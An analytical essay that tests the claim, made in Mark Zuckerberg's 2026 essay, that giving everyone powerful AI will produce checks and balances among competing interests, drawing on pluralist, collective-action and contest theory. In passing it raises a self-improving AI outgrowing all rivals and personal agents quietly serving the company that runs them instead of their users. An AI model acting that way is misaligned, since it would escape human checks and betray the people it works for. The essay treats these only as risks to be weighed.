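# Do checks and balances emerge when many people with competing interests all have powerful AI?

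## The claim that competing interests will check each other

Advanced artificial intelligence may give a great deal of power to whoever controls it, and people who worry about this disagree over the remedy. Some want only a few careful organisations, under close supervision, to hold the most capable systems. Others want nearly everyone to have them. They reason that people, companies and governments pursue different ends, so each will use its own AI to resist the others. Their view, the emergent balance claim, is that wide access to powerful AI, together with competing interests, is enough to keep any actor from dominating the others. The balance is "emergent" because, like a market price, it results from many separate decisions without anyone having to design it.

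Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made the fullest recent case for the claim in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, which he expects people to be using within a few years.

### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg starts from the observation that people make different trade-offs among the things they care about. He sees no technical way to make one AI serve everyone's opposing interests. A single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone, even if its builders meant well. He is arguing against a familiar picture of AI safety, in which researchers take as long as they need to build one system that the world can trust.

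Zuckerberg argues that if no ruler, human or artificial, can serve everyone, safety has to come from how capability is distributed. His model is democratic government, in which people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other to lead towards ...". He concludes that superintelligence should be delivered to everyone. He borrows the phrase from constitutional government but expects the checks to arise without anyone drafting them. Constitutional checks are written down. A court can strike down a statute, for example, because a founding document gives it that power.

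Zuckerberg supports the claim with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he expects courts would become fairer and more efficient than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could probably break into almost any technical system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to harden and update every system. Finally, a lone business with superintelligence would outcompete all others and leave a duller, less prosperous market, but if everyone had it, far more people could create new things and the gains would spread.

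Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to the AI systems themselves. He wants many agents with different goals to check and compete with one another, and he wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for their own use. He told Axios in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that others raise.

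The claim relies on three technical ideas. A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user with some independence. It can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Zuckerberg says his agent plans a recipe for him and his daughter each weekend and orders the ingredients. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download and run on suitable hardware. People in this debate often call such models "open source." Most people instead use AI by sending requests to a company's machines, and the company can change the model or cut them off. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI, which requires chips, buildings to house them, and electricity. Someone who can run ten thousand copies of a model day and night can do far more with it than someone who can afford only an hour of a single copy.

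Meta's plans touch on each of these. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, and a return to releasing open models. He also redefines alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. He says an aligned agent shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and he objects to laboratories that build in their own moral views. He then argues that people will not trust agents that work against them, so once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, alignment to individuals will by definition be solved. But mass adoption would show only that people trust their agents, and people can trust a product that serves its maker in ways they never notice.

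Zuckerberg writes that a state in which billions of people rely on aligned agents "should be sufficient to establish the necessary balance of power", though he also asks for some deliberate measures, including a role for Meta's board in approving safety criteria and early government access to new models. The part worth arguing about is whether wide access is sufficient, since few people would deny that it helps in some way.

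It is also fairly new in his writing. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he already wanted superintelligence for everyone, mainly so that people could pursue their own aspirations. He gave safety as a reason for Meta to be careful about what it open sourced. A year later he presented distribution as the source of safety.

### The 2015 version and its critics

Sam Altman and Elon Musk had reached a similar position more than a decade earlier. In May 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. When the two launched OpenAI that December, its announcement said that AI should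 be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible (OpenAI, 2015). The original announcement said "as is possible safely", wording reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and quoted a day later in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and that humanity's collective force restrains the bad ones, so "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. His mechanism differs slightly from Zuckerberg's, because Altman was counting on good people to outnumber bad ones, while Zuckerberg relies on rivalry, which could work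 even among selfish people if the rivals are strong enough to stop each other.

Scott Alexander, a blogger on science and rationality, replied within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worried about the wrong kind of person. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work before the testing is done, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon the AI is used. Alexander added that giving everyone an AI assumes that people can control it and that there will be a period when everyone has one. If AI went from animal-level to far beyond human ability within weeks, there would be no such period.

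Alexander also considered the case in which OpenAI's plan would work, where progress is slow and control is easy. He argued that older restraints would already do much to keep any one group from gaining too much power. Competitors caught up with Microsoft when people feared that it would control computing, and governments tend to act against anyone who begins to rival them. He concluded that wide distribution would add little under these safe conditions and would be disastrous otherwise. The argument depends on governments noticing in time and being willing to act, which Alexander largely took for granted. A supporter of the emergent balance claim could fairly reply that a government with the best AI may itself be the actor that needs checking.

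In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) separated the control problem (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) from the political problem (getting the people who use them to serve the common good). Openness helps with the political problem in one respect, by making it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of AI. But it makes the control problem harder by making the race between developers closer. If making a finished system safe took six more months, a developer who did that work might lose the lead to one who skipped it.

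Bostrom also asked who gains when everyone shares ideas. In a toy model, each researcher finds any given key idea at rate *r* per year, and building an AI takes *k* such ideas. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), while a team of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. If the team has ten people and *ry* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, its advantage is about 6.6 to 1 when one idea is needed and about 290 to 1 when three are. Sharing ideas removes most of that advantage, which could help balance, but the main differences left are in compute and data, and compute follows existing wealth fairly closely. If compute is plentiful and only one insight is missing, a small group could combine that insight with the shared ideas and take control of the future.

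He was also unconvinced that many AIs would check one another in ways that protect humans. He noted that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw. Even if a balance did form, he doubted that it would last without a state strong enough to regulate the competing AIs and enforce the law, and such a state is itself a check that somebody has to build.

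### Having the tool and controlling it

OpenAI's later history shows that AI for "everyone" can mean shared benefits or access without many competing providers. In 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI drew nearer, since the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. Musk replied "Yup", according to correspondence later published by OpenAI and reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Ten years on, in OpenAI's *Our principles*, Altman preferred power held "in a decentralized way by people" to power held by a few companies. Euronews (2026) described his remedy as giving everyone access. As The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out, he did not propose many competing providers as an alternative, so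 OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising.

Access to a tool means being able to use it, while control means deciding what it does, whom it favours, what it costs and whether it stays available. Users who download an open-weight model and have the hardware to run it get a good deal of control, but an account with a hosted service mostly gives access. Zuckerberg's private mode would cover one part of control, who sees the data. That would go well beyond Meta's practice in August 2026, when Axios reported that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its assistant, though Meta had recently added an incognito mode.

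Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, puts more weight on the number of suppliers. He contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people happen to build one supreme AI first, with a "Plural" one, in which almost everyone has access to many models. Safety in the Singleton future depends on flawless design, whereas the Plural future relies on widespread capability and the checks that come with it. Naam thinks historical evidence supports the Plural side strongly enough that its opponents bear the burden of proof, because concentrated power has caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, while runaway AI remains largely a thought experiment.

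These two options don't cover every possibility. Bostrom uses "singleton" for any world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. Many people could jointly steer that agency, so a world can solve its coordination problems without an AI philosopher-king. Naam's position is also less absolute than the contrast suggests. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) likened AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons, and favoured competition among several closed laboratories, supplemented by open-weight models. But he said he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

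Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares the goal but doubts it will happen on its own. In his essay "Balance of power" (December 2025), he argues that diffusion must be actively brought about, and made mandatory if necessary. If he is right, the claim faces some difficulty at its first step, because somebody would need enough power to make the owners of AI share it, and that power would also need a check.

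### What has to be true

Zuckerberg expects people to check each other "economically, socially, politically", and these are different kinds of power. Economic power is the ability to set the terms on which others work, buy and sell. Social power is influence over what people believe and whom they admire or shun. Political power is the ability to shape the rules that bind everyone and to have them enforced. People who check each other in one need not do so in another. For example, two manufacturers that compete for customers may lobby together for the same tariff.

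A check is also different from a balance of power. A check is one actor's ability to stop or penalise a particular act of another, while a balance of power is a distribution in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. A tenant whose AI lawyer wins back a deposit has checked the landlord, but if the landlord owns most of the housing in town, the tenant will still have to rent from it next year. The emergent balance claim needs six conditions to hold for many such checks to produce a balance.

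1. Access is wide. The people who are supposed to do the checking need AI close to the best that exists. A company can help most directly here, by giving its product away. But if a few actors keep much stronger systems for themselves, everyone else brings a weaker tool to every contest.

2. Users control their agents. An agent has to side with its user even when the user's interests conflict with those of the company that runs it. Otherwise a billion personal agents could amount to a billion instruments of a few companies.

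3. Equal tools offset unequal resources. When both sides get the same AI lawyer, the gap between them has to shrink. It may not if the richer side can buy more compute, which Meta's proposed auction would allow, or already has better data and more to invest. In that case equal access would preserve the old inequality or widen it.

4. People can organise. One person with an excellent agent can contest a bill, but stopping a bad law or breaking a monopoly usually takes many people acting together. If each leaves the work to someone else, a small and well-organised group can win against a majority that has more capability in total.

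5. No actor can outgrow or dispense with the rest. Workers, customers and voters can restrain the powerful partly because the powerful need them, so a strike means nothing to an owner who needs no workers. Zuckerberg himself allows that a self-improving AI on a fraction of the world's compute might overtake everyone else combined, and no ordinary rival could check an actor that had done so.

6. Conflict stays short of disaster. Many checks work after the fact, through a lawsuit or a lost election, and they assume that the injured party is still around to respond. Zuckerberg's answer to misuse is that defenders will have more compute than attackers. If one attack can nevertheless do irreparable harm before anyone reacts, an even spread of power only adds to the number of people able to launch it.

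## Theories that predict balance

The idea that rivals can keep one another in check is much older than AI. Several theories explain how this could happen, and most define the circumstances more carefully than Zuckerberg's essay does. One of the earliest still in regular use comes from James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution and defended it in newspaper essays while the states were deciding whether to adopt it. He made two arguments, one about the variety of interests in a large country and one about rival offices within a government.

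### Madison on factions and offices

In *The Federalist 10* (November 1787), Madison asked how a popular government could survive faction. He defined a faction as any group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the good of the whole community. He argued that removing the causes of faction would require abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He rejected the first as worse than the problem and the second as impossible, so he turned to controlling faction's effects.

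Madison did not worry much about a minority faction. It could obstruct the government and disturb the country, but the majority could outvote it. A majority faction was harder to stop because voting would give it what it wanted. Madison proposed a large republic as the solution. A small society has few distinct interests, so one of them will often include most of the people, who also live close enough together to make plans. A large republic has many more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. Even if it does, its members will have trouble discovering how numerous they are and acting together.

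Madison's argument resembles the emergent balance claim, because a large population disagrees without anyone arranging it. But it relies on votes, and on a government that can enforce the result, to restrain minorities. Mancur Olson and E. E. Schattschneider later disputed whether organised minorities lose votes as reliably as Madison supposed, and a small group with much better AI than everyone else might gain power without winning a vote. Madison's protection against majorities also depends on organising being hard, whereas the emergent balance claim requires it to be easy. An agent that can find a thousand allies in an afternoon would help tenants resist a landlord, but it would also help members of a hostile majority find each other and turn on an unpopular minority. It is hard to see how to get the first effect without the second.

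Madison's other argument is in *The Federalist 51*, from February 1788, which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and most of the essay explains how to arrange this. He argued that officials should depend as little as possible on other branches for their appointment or pay. If the legislature controlled judges' salaries, for example, the judges would be independent in name only.

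Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he favoured splitting it into two chambers and strengthening the executive. Dividing power between the national and state governments added further protection. He was trying to correct for differences in strength between the branches that he could already see, and giving every branch the same powerful tool would not have done that.

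### Groups that answer other groups

In the twentieth century, political scientists extended the argument about factions to organised groups of every kind. David Truman, in *The Governmental Process* (1951), drew attention to potential groups, people who share an interest but have had no reason to organise. If a factory starts to pollute a river, the anglers downstream may form an association, and a politician who expects this may oppose the factory before they organise. Wikisum's *The governmental process*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, says its main point is that threatened groups act and that their competition is the "balance wheel" of American politics.

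Personal agents could make this mechanism work better than it did in 1951. An agent that reads every planning notice could warn the anglers early, draft their objection and find others on the river who object. According to the same notes, though, Truman thought such groups could arise because of American federalism, liberty and rights. In a country without those rights, an agent could still find the other anglers, but the police may stop them from meeting.

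Robert Dahl, the best-known theorist of pluralism, explained more fully what holds such a system together. Pluralism is the view that political outcomes reflect competition among many groups, none of which wins everywhere. It allows for unequal power but, as *Neo-Pluralism* (1983) explains, assumes that the inequality is "noncumulative," meaning that most people have some source of power and no single asset, such as money, gives anyone too much of it. A manufacturer may have money while a union has members and a church has moral authority, and none can simply buy what the others have.

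AI could upset that assumption. If money buys compute, and compute supplies legal skill, research and persuasion, then the people with the most money will also have the most of these other resources. But a cheap agent might also give a tenants' association expertise it could never afford before, and the size of its membership would then count for more. Which happens depends largely on how much more a rich user can get out of AI than a poor one.

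In *Polyarchy*, Dahl (1971) defined polyarchies as real governments that fall short of ideal democracy but let most adults participate and allow open opposition. He listed eight institutional guarantees, including freedom to form organisations, alternative sources of information, and free and fair elections. He argued that the more the harm to a government from suppressing its opponents exceeds the harm from tolerating them, the more likely it is to tolerate them and the better the chance of a competitive system. He called the resulting condition "mutual security", because the government can safely lose power and the opposition can expect to survive.

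This is one of the better theories for Zuckerberg's purposes because it doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter on Dahl's earlier work, describes the similarly modest aim of harnessing people's competitive energies so that no one can impose their will on everybody else. But AI could change both of Dahl's costs. Citizens with capable agents could raise the cost of suppression by documenting abuses and filing thousands of lawsuits, while a government with automated surveillance could lower it by finding the organisers more easily. We can't tell which effect is larger just from knowing that both sides have AI.

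Dahl himself grew less content with the system he had described. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, summarised Dahl's early view as "minorities rule", in which organised minorities bargain while most people take little part. In this view, the system survives partly because politically active people agree on its rules. Krouse argued that Dahl's later calls for fuller democracy broke more sharply with this view than Dahl admitted. In 1976, Dahl and Charles Lindblom also wrote that they had been wrong to treat business as just another interest group.

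The economist John Kenneth Galbraith found a similar process in markets. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that the best answer to economic power was countervailing power, which grows up on the other side of the market. His examples were trade unions facing large employers and chain stores facing large food companies. Concentrated power on one side gives people on the other side a reason to combine. A food company that charges far above its costs creates a profit that someone else could take. One household cannot take it, but a retailer with hundreds of shops can take some of it by threatening to stock another brand.

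The New York Review of Books described countervailing power as a supposed tendency of the system to balance masses of power automatically. But Galbraith thought that supporting it had become perhaps the federal government's main domestic task in peacetime. The mechanism also requires each side to have something the other wants, so a union with an excellent AI negotiator would still lose most of its leverage if AI could do its members' work.

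James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, economists who studied politics, raised a different problem in *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that groups would go on exploiting one another even if they all had equal power. Suppose three groups each want a yearly project that is worth $10 million to that group and costs $12 million, split equally among all three through taxes. Any two groups can vote to fund both their projects. Each of the two then gains $10 million and pays $8 million, while the third pays $8 million and gets nothing. If each group is on the winning side in two years out of three, then over those three years each receives $20 million in benefits and pays $24 million in taxes, so all three are poorer even though none has dominated the others.

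Pluralists answered that people belong to several groups at once and will restrain each of them. A steelworker is also a consumer who pays more for a car when a tariff raises the price of steel. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that this has some effect but thought it was weak, because in any decision about steel the worker's job matters much more than the price of a car. Zuckerberg expects competing interests to produce "positive outcomes" as well as balance, and Buchanan and Tullock's argument gives a reason to treat the two separately.

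### The narrow corridor

Truman and Galbraith were mostly describing the United States, where a working state already existed. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson asked how such states come about. Their paper *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017) models a contest between a state, run by a ruler or a group of elites, and a civil society made up of everyone else. In the 2018 version, both sides can invest in becoming more powerful. Similar starting conditions can lead to a weak state, a despotic state that dominates society, or a state that keeps competing with society. The state that keeps competing develops the greatest capacity of the three.

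In this theory, competition between state and society makes both stronger. That helps the case for spreading AI widely, because a common worry is that a country that divides power will lose to one that concentrates it. Robinson told Prospect that in China the state dominates society, while in Yemen or Lebanon society more or less dominates the state. He and Acemoglu call the space between these conditions the "narrow corridor", which is also the title of their 2019 book. Within it, according to MIT News, state and society develop in tandem, each having to keep up with the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

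Better tools would help citizens keep up with the state, but would not by themselves put a country in the corridor or keep it there. Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (2020) quotes the book's warning that if society slackens, a restrained state can quickly turn despotic. If one ministry or company can use AI to double its capabilities in a few months while unions, legislatures and courts take years to respond, society may fall behind even with wide access to last year's models.

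The history in the book does not suggest that balance is the normal result of rivalry, either. Europe and ancient China both had rivals with conflicting interests. The book attributes Europe's path partly to a "fortuitous balance". China was once a collection of city-states where a political adviser could write that the people were masters of the gods, but by the fourth century BCE, as MIT News recounts, its rulers were building a much more powerful state, which became the Qin empire.

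### Whether someone has to design the checks

Several critics of Zuckerberg's essay have objected to the word "naturally". Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* argues that democratic checks and balances "are designed" and depend on constitutions, due process, enforceable rights and institutions able to constrain one another. Competing interests may reach an equilibrium, but they may also collude, start an arms race or capture the regulator. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with formal checks among all four, but concedes that these checks, too, presuppose a governance structure that can distribute power.

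The objection applies to some of the theories much more than to others:

| Mechanism | What arises without a designer | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Many factions in a large republic | Different interests | Votes, and a government that enforces the result |
| Rival offices | Officeholders' ambition | A constitution that creates the offices and their powers |
| Potential groups | People's reaction to a threat | Freedom to organise, and officials who respond |
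| Mutual security | Each side's estimate of what suppression would cost | Enough strength on both sides to make suppression expensive |
| Countervailing power | Profit from resisting a powerful seller or employer | Enforceable contracts and, for most unions, legal protection |
| State and society in competition | Each side's effort to keep up | Fairly even strength near the start |

Dahl's mutual security and the narrow corridor assume the least existing law, since they are partly about how law-governed politics begins. But both assume that neither side can easily crush the other, which is close to assuming the balance that is supposed to emerge. Zuckerberg's own lawyer example belongs with the mechanisms that assume more law, because a superintelligent lawyer is useful to a tenant only if a judge will hear the case and the landlord has to obey the judgment.

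Pluralists can reply that rivals bargained over institutions, so a designed check may itself have emerged from competition. Madison gave an early version of this argument. He reasoned that where there is no government, even strong individuals accept one that also protects the weak, because they cannot be sure of staying strong. He expected powerful factions to eventually want such a government for the same reason. Buchanan and Tullock similarly hoped that once interest groups had fought until none could expect a lasting advantage, all might agree to new rules that limited the fighting. They doubted that the United States had reached that point.

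Dahl went further and argued that institutions depend on the society beneath them. Wikisum's *Preface to democratic theory*, another set of student notes, quotes his view that the American constitution lasted "because our society is essentially democratic", and that people who credit the constitution for American democracy have cause and effect backwards. If he was right, a country where power is widely spread may create or repair its own courts and legislatures, but even an excellent constitution may be ignored where power is concentrated.

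As history, the reply is fairly persuasive. It gives less support to the claim that wide access is sufficient, partly because the bargain depends on uncertainty about who will be strong later. A company or government that expects its AI to keep it permanently ahead has little reason to accept rules that would protect it if it fell behind. The bargain also covers only those strong enough to take part, so rivals can check one another for generations while most people are excluded. Dahl noted that Britain had a highly developed system of political competition by the end of the eighteenth century, but that only a tiny fraction of its people could participate fully until Parliament widened the suffrage in 1867 and 1884. When he was writing, Switzerland had one of the most competitive systems in the world, but women there could not vote in national elections.

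### The lawyer example as a contest

Suppose that the courts do exist and work reasonably well. It is still not obvious that giving both sides the same AI lawyer would make cases fairer. Tullock later devised a simple model of contests, now widely used in economics, that helps to show what the lawyer example assumes. If two sides put resources x₁ and x₂ into a dispute, side *i* wins with probability

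pᵢ = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)

With more than two sides, the denominator is the sum of xⱼ^r over all of them. The exponent *r* measures how strongly extra resources affect the result. When *r* is 1, a side that puts in ten times as much has odds of ten to one. Extra resources count for more when *r* is above 1 and less when it is below 1, and at zero they make no difference.

The example now adds an AI lawyer that makes every dollar of legal spending five times as effective. The table gives the chance of winning for the side with the advantage, whether in AI or money.

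| Situation | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending, AI on one side only | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| Equal spending, AI on both sides | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Spending of 10 to 1, AI on both sides | 76% | 91% | 99% |

The first two rows show Zuckerberg's thought experiment, and he is right about them. When *r* is 1, a side that alone has the tool has an 83% chance of winning, and giving it to the other side makes the contest even again. The third row is closer to his complaint about courts today, where one side often has more money. If AI multiplies both sides' efforts by five, the fives cancel, so the richer side has the same chance of winning as it would if neither side had AI.

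A tool of this kind therefore levels a contest between rich and poor only if it also lowers *r*, the return to extra resources. It might do so in simple disputes. A dispute over a rental deposit may involve a lease and a dozen photographs, and once both agents have read them and found the relevant law, a richer landlord can gain little by spending more. In a patent case with millions of documents, the side with more compute can search further and test more arguments. AI could also raise *r*. Serious Insights worries that it would flood courts with machine-written claims and motions, which would favour whoever could pay for the best checking and the best human lawyers.

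A free allowance of AI supports Zuckerberg's argument better. Suppose the sides spend 10 and 1, and each also receives free legal help worth 10. With *r* at 1, the contest is 20 against 11, and the richer side's chance of winning falls from 91% to about 65%. The allowance helps because it is most of what the poorer side has but only half of what the richer side has, so additional money buys less of an advantage. The effect shrinks if the richer side buys much more compute.

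Zuckerberg also says that an exclusive AI lawyer could help someone win who is wrong on the merits. The model can account for the merits by giving the poorer side a case good enough to win 75% of the time against an equally resourced opponent. If the richer side again spends ten times as much and both sides use the same AI, the poorer side wins about 49% of the time when *r* is 0.5, 23% when it is 1, and 3% when it is 2. The better case wins reliably only when resources have little effect on the outcome.

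Courts can influence how much a litigant's wealth matters. Limiting the length of filings or the number of witnesses, or throwing out repetitive motions, gives a rich litigant fewer useful ways to spend money. The result of the "everyone gets a lawyer" experiment thus depends partly on procedural rules that somebody has to write and enforce. Estimating *r* in actual disputes, and finding out whether AI is changing it, requires evidence from real courts.

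Fairness is only half of what Zuckerberg promises, since he also expects courts to become more efficient. Suppose that two equally placed sides are fighting over a prize worth *V*, and that both can afford to spend as much as they like. Each chooses its spending *x*, given the other side's spending *y*, to make its expected winnings minus its costs as large as possible:

V · x^r / (x^r + y^r) − x

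Each side keeps spending until an extra dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. For the first side, this happens when V · r · x^(r−1) · y^r / (x^r + y^r)² equals 1. Equal sides spend the same amount, so *y* equals *x* and the expression simplifies to rV/(4x). This equals 1 when each side spends rV/4.

If the prize is $100,000 and *r* is 1, each side spends $25,000, so together they spend half the value of the prize. At *r* = 2 they spend all of it. Above 2 this solution no longer holds, because both sides would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. These amounts do not depend on how powerful the AI is. A tool that makes both sides five times as effective may give the judge five times as much to read, but at *r* = 1 each side still spends $25,000 for the same even odds.

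Giving both sides the tool can cost more than giving it to one. When only one side has the fivefold tool and *r* is 1, each spends about $13,900, because the weaker side has less to gain from fighting hard and the stronger side can win without doing so. Giving the weaker side the same tool makes the contest fair but raises total spending from about $27,800 to $50,000.

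## Theories of why organised minorities win

The contest model treats each side as one actor that decides how much to spend, which fits a tenant and a landlord reasonably well. But in Meta's essay, Zuckerberg also expects people to check businesses and governments. In those conflicts, one side may be millions of people, none of whom can decide for the rest. Several theorists have argued that such a side often loses to a small, organised one, even when its members are just as capable and have as much at stake in total.

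### A $10 rule and five firms

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would take $10 from each of 10 million people and give the $100 million to five firms, $20 million each. Without AI, reading the proposal and writing a useful objection costs a person $50 worth of time. An AI agent cuts that cost to $1. Suppose also that one person's effort raises the chance of defeating the rule by one in a million.

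The effort is worth a thousandth of a cent to the person who makes it ($10 × 1/1,000,000). The cost has fallen by 98%, but it is still 100,000 times the benefit, so anyone who cares only about the money will stay out.

One person's effort to defeat the rule is worth $100 to the 10 million people as a group, because they all share in the improved chance of success. It was therefore worth making even when it cost $50. The main obstacle has always been that whoever pays gets almost none of the $100. People leave the work to others because they will enjoy the outcome either way, which economists call free riding.

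The firms can use the same AI. If a similar effort on their side raises the chance of the rule passing by one in a million, the sums look like this:

| Who acts | Stake | Value of one effort | Worth $50? | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One citizen | $10 | $0.00001 | No | No |
| One firm | $20 million | $20 | No | Yes |
| Five firms together | $100 million | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| All citizens together | $100 million | $100 | Yes | Yes |

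If the tool costs $50, a firm acting alone would lose money, so the five firms would have to agree to split the bill. At $1, each firm would go ahead without asking the others. In general, acting alone is worthwhile when the stake multiplied by the change in probability exceeds the cost. The price cut therefore lowers the necessary stake from $50 million to $1 million, which changes what the firms do but not what the citizens do, because each citizen has only $10 to lose.

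Real people are less calculating than this. Many of them vote, sign petitions and turn up at hearings out of anger or duty, and those motives will more often be enough when taking part costs $1 than when it costs $50. If a tenth of the 10 million objected on principle, that would be a million objections, enough to defeat the rule if each really counted for one in a million. But each would probably count for less, because a million letters from agents would show an official very little about how much people care, whereas a handwritten letter shows that somebody cared enough to write it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in hiring, where AI makes it easy to send a customised application and employers struggle to pick the right candidate from so many.

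### Why large groups stay unorganised

The economist Mancur Olson gave this reasoning its general form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Economists and political scientists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as an individual acts on their own interest. In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry summarising the theory, Olson listed Galbraith's countervailing power and the pluralists' theory of groups among the ideas that relied on this assumption. Truman's anglers would all gain from a cleaner river, but each would gain just as much if the others ran the association.

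Olson thought a group could overcome the problem if it was small enough. When two equal firms share a benefit, each gets half of what its own lobbying achieves. With ten equal members the share is a tenth, and with a million it is a millionth. Small groups can also bargain. If one of two firms stops contributing, the other will notice the difference and may stop too, so both have a reason to make a deal. In a group of a million, one person's refusal has no noticeable effect on the others, so it gives them no reason to negotiate. An AI agent can make it very easy to contact all million members, but each refusal will still have no noticeable effect on the rest of the group.

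Large groups can succeed if they have what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates cooperatives pay farmers, and medical associations have offered members journals, referrals and insurance. Econlib describes Olson's related "by-product theory," in which an organisation sells something to its members and spends the profit on lobbying.

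Personal agents would fit the by-product theory quite well. People might subscribe to an agent because it books their travel and disputes their bills, and the company behind it could spend part of the revenue fighting rules that hurt its customers. Nobody would need to care about the $10 rule. But the company would choose which rules to fight, and it might be one of the five firms.

Olson's main evidence was the number of groups that had never organised. He knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them, and the unemployed had not organised anywhere. Established groups had better access to selective incentives, so doctors and lawyers usually organised before labour unions did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. He concluded that collective action tends to favour people who are already well placed.

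Some of Olson's evidence is more encouraging for supporters of AI. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that town merchants organised easily, while country people were too dispersed to. Olson agreed, but added that this handicap had become far smaller in developed countries and persisted where rural transport and communications were poor. Better communication can therefore help a scattered group, though it was apparently not enough for consumers, who had the same roads and telephones as the farmers but no cooperative to collect their dues.

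In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider complained that business and the better-off dominated the organised groups that made up what he called the pressure system. He wrote that the chorus in the pluralists' heaven sang "with a strong upper-class accent". Measuring how far this bias affects decisions requires statistical studies.

Schattschneider also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many bystanders join it. The winning side in a private conflict wants to keep it private, and the losing side has a reason to involve more people. If he was right, AI may help the weaker side most by telling people that the conflict exists. Five firms hoping to pass the $10 rule unnoticed would be worse off if 10 million agents told their users about it, even if most users only complained and remembered it at the next election. The companies that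 decide what agents mention would then have considerable influence over which conflicts become public.

### How industries use the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that what an organised industry wants from government is the state's power to coerce. He claimed that industries "as a rule" acquire the regulations that govern them, and that those regulations mainly serve the industries. This became the standard account of capture, in which interests steer the public rule or regulator that was meant to restrain them, though Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

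Stigler observed that industries often prefer restrictions on competitors to cash, since cash would attract newcomers who would share it. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although a direct payment of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as much. Railroads used state rules to limit competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

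He believed that voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. But they elect representatives who decide hundreds of questions, and no voter gains much from studying any one of them. AI seems more likely to weaken this part of the theory than Olson's. An agent could read every bill and tell its user what each would cost, so fewer bad rules would survive because voters didn't know about them. The user would still have to choose between candidates who each hold many positions. Someone who learns that her representative supported the $10 rule may vote for him anyway because she likes his position on schools.

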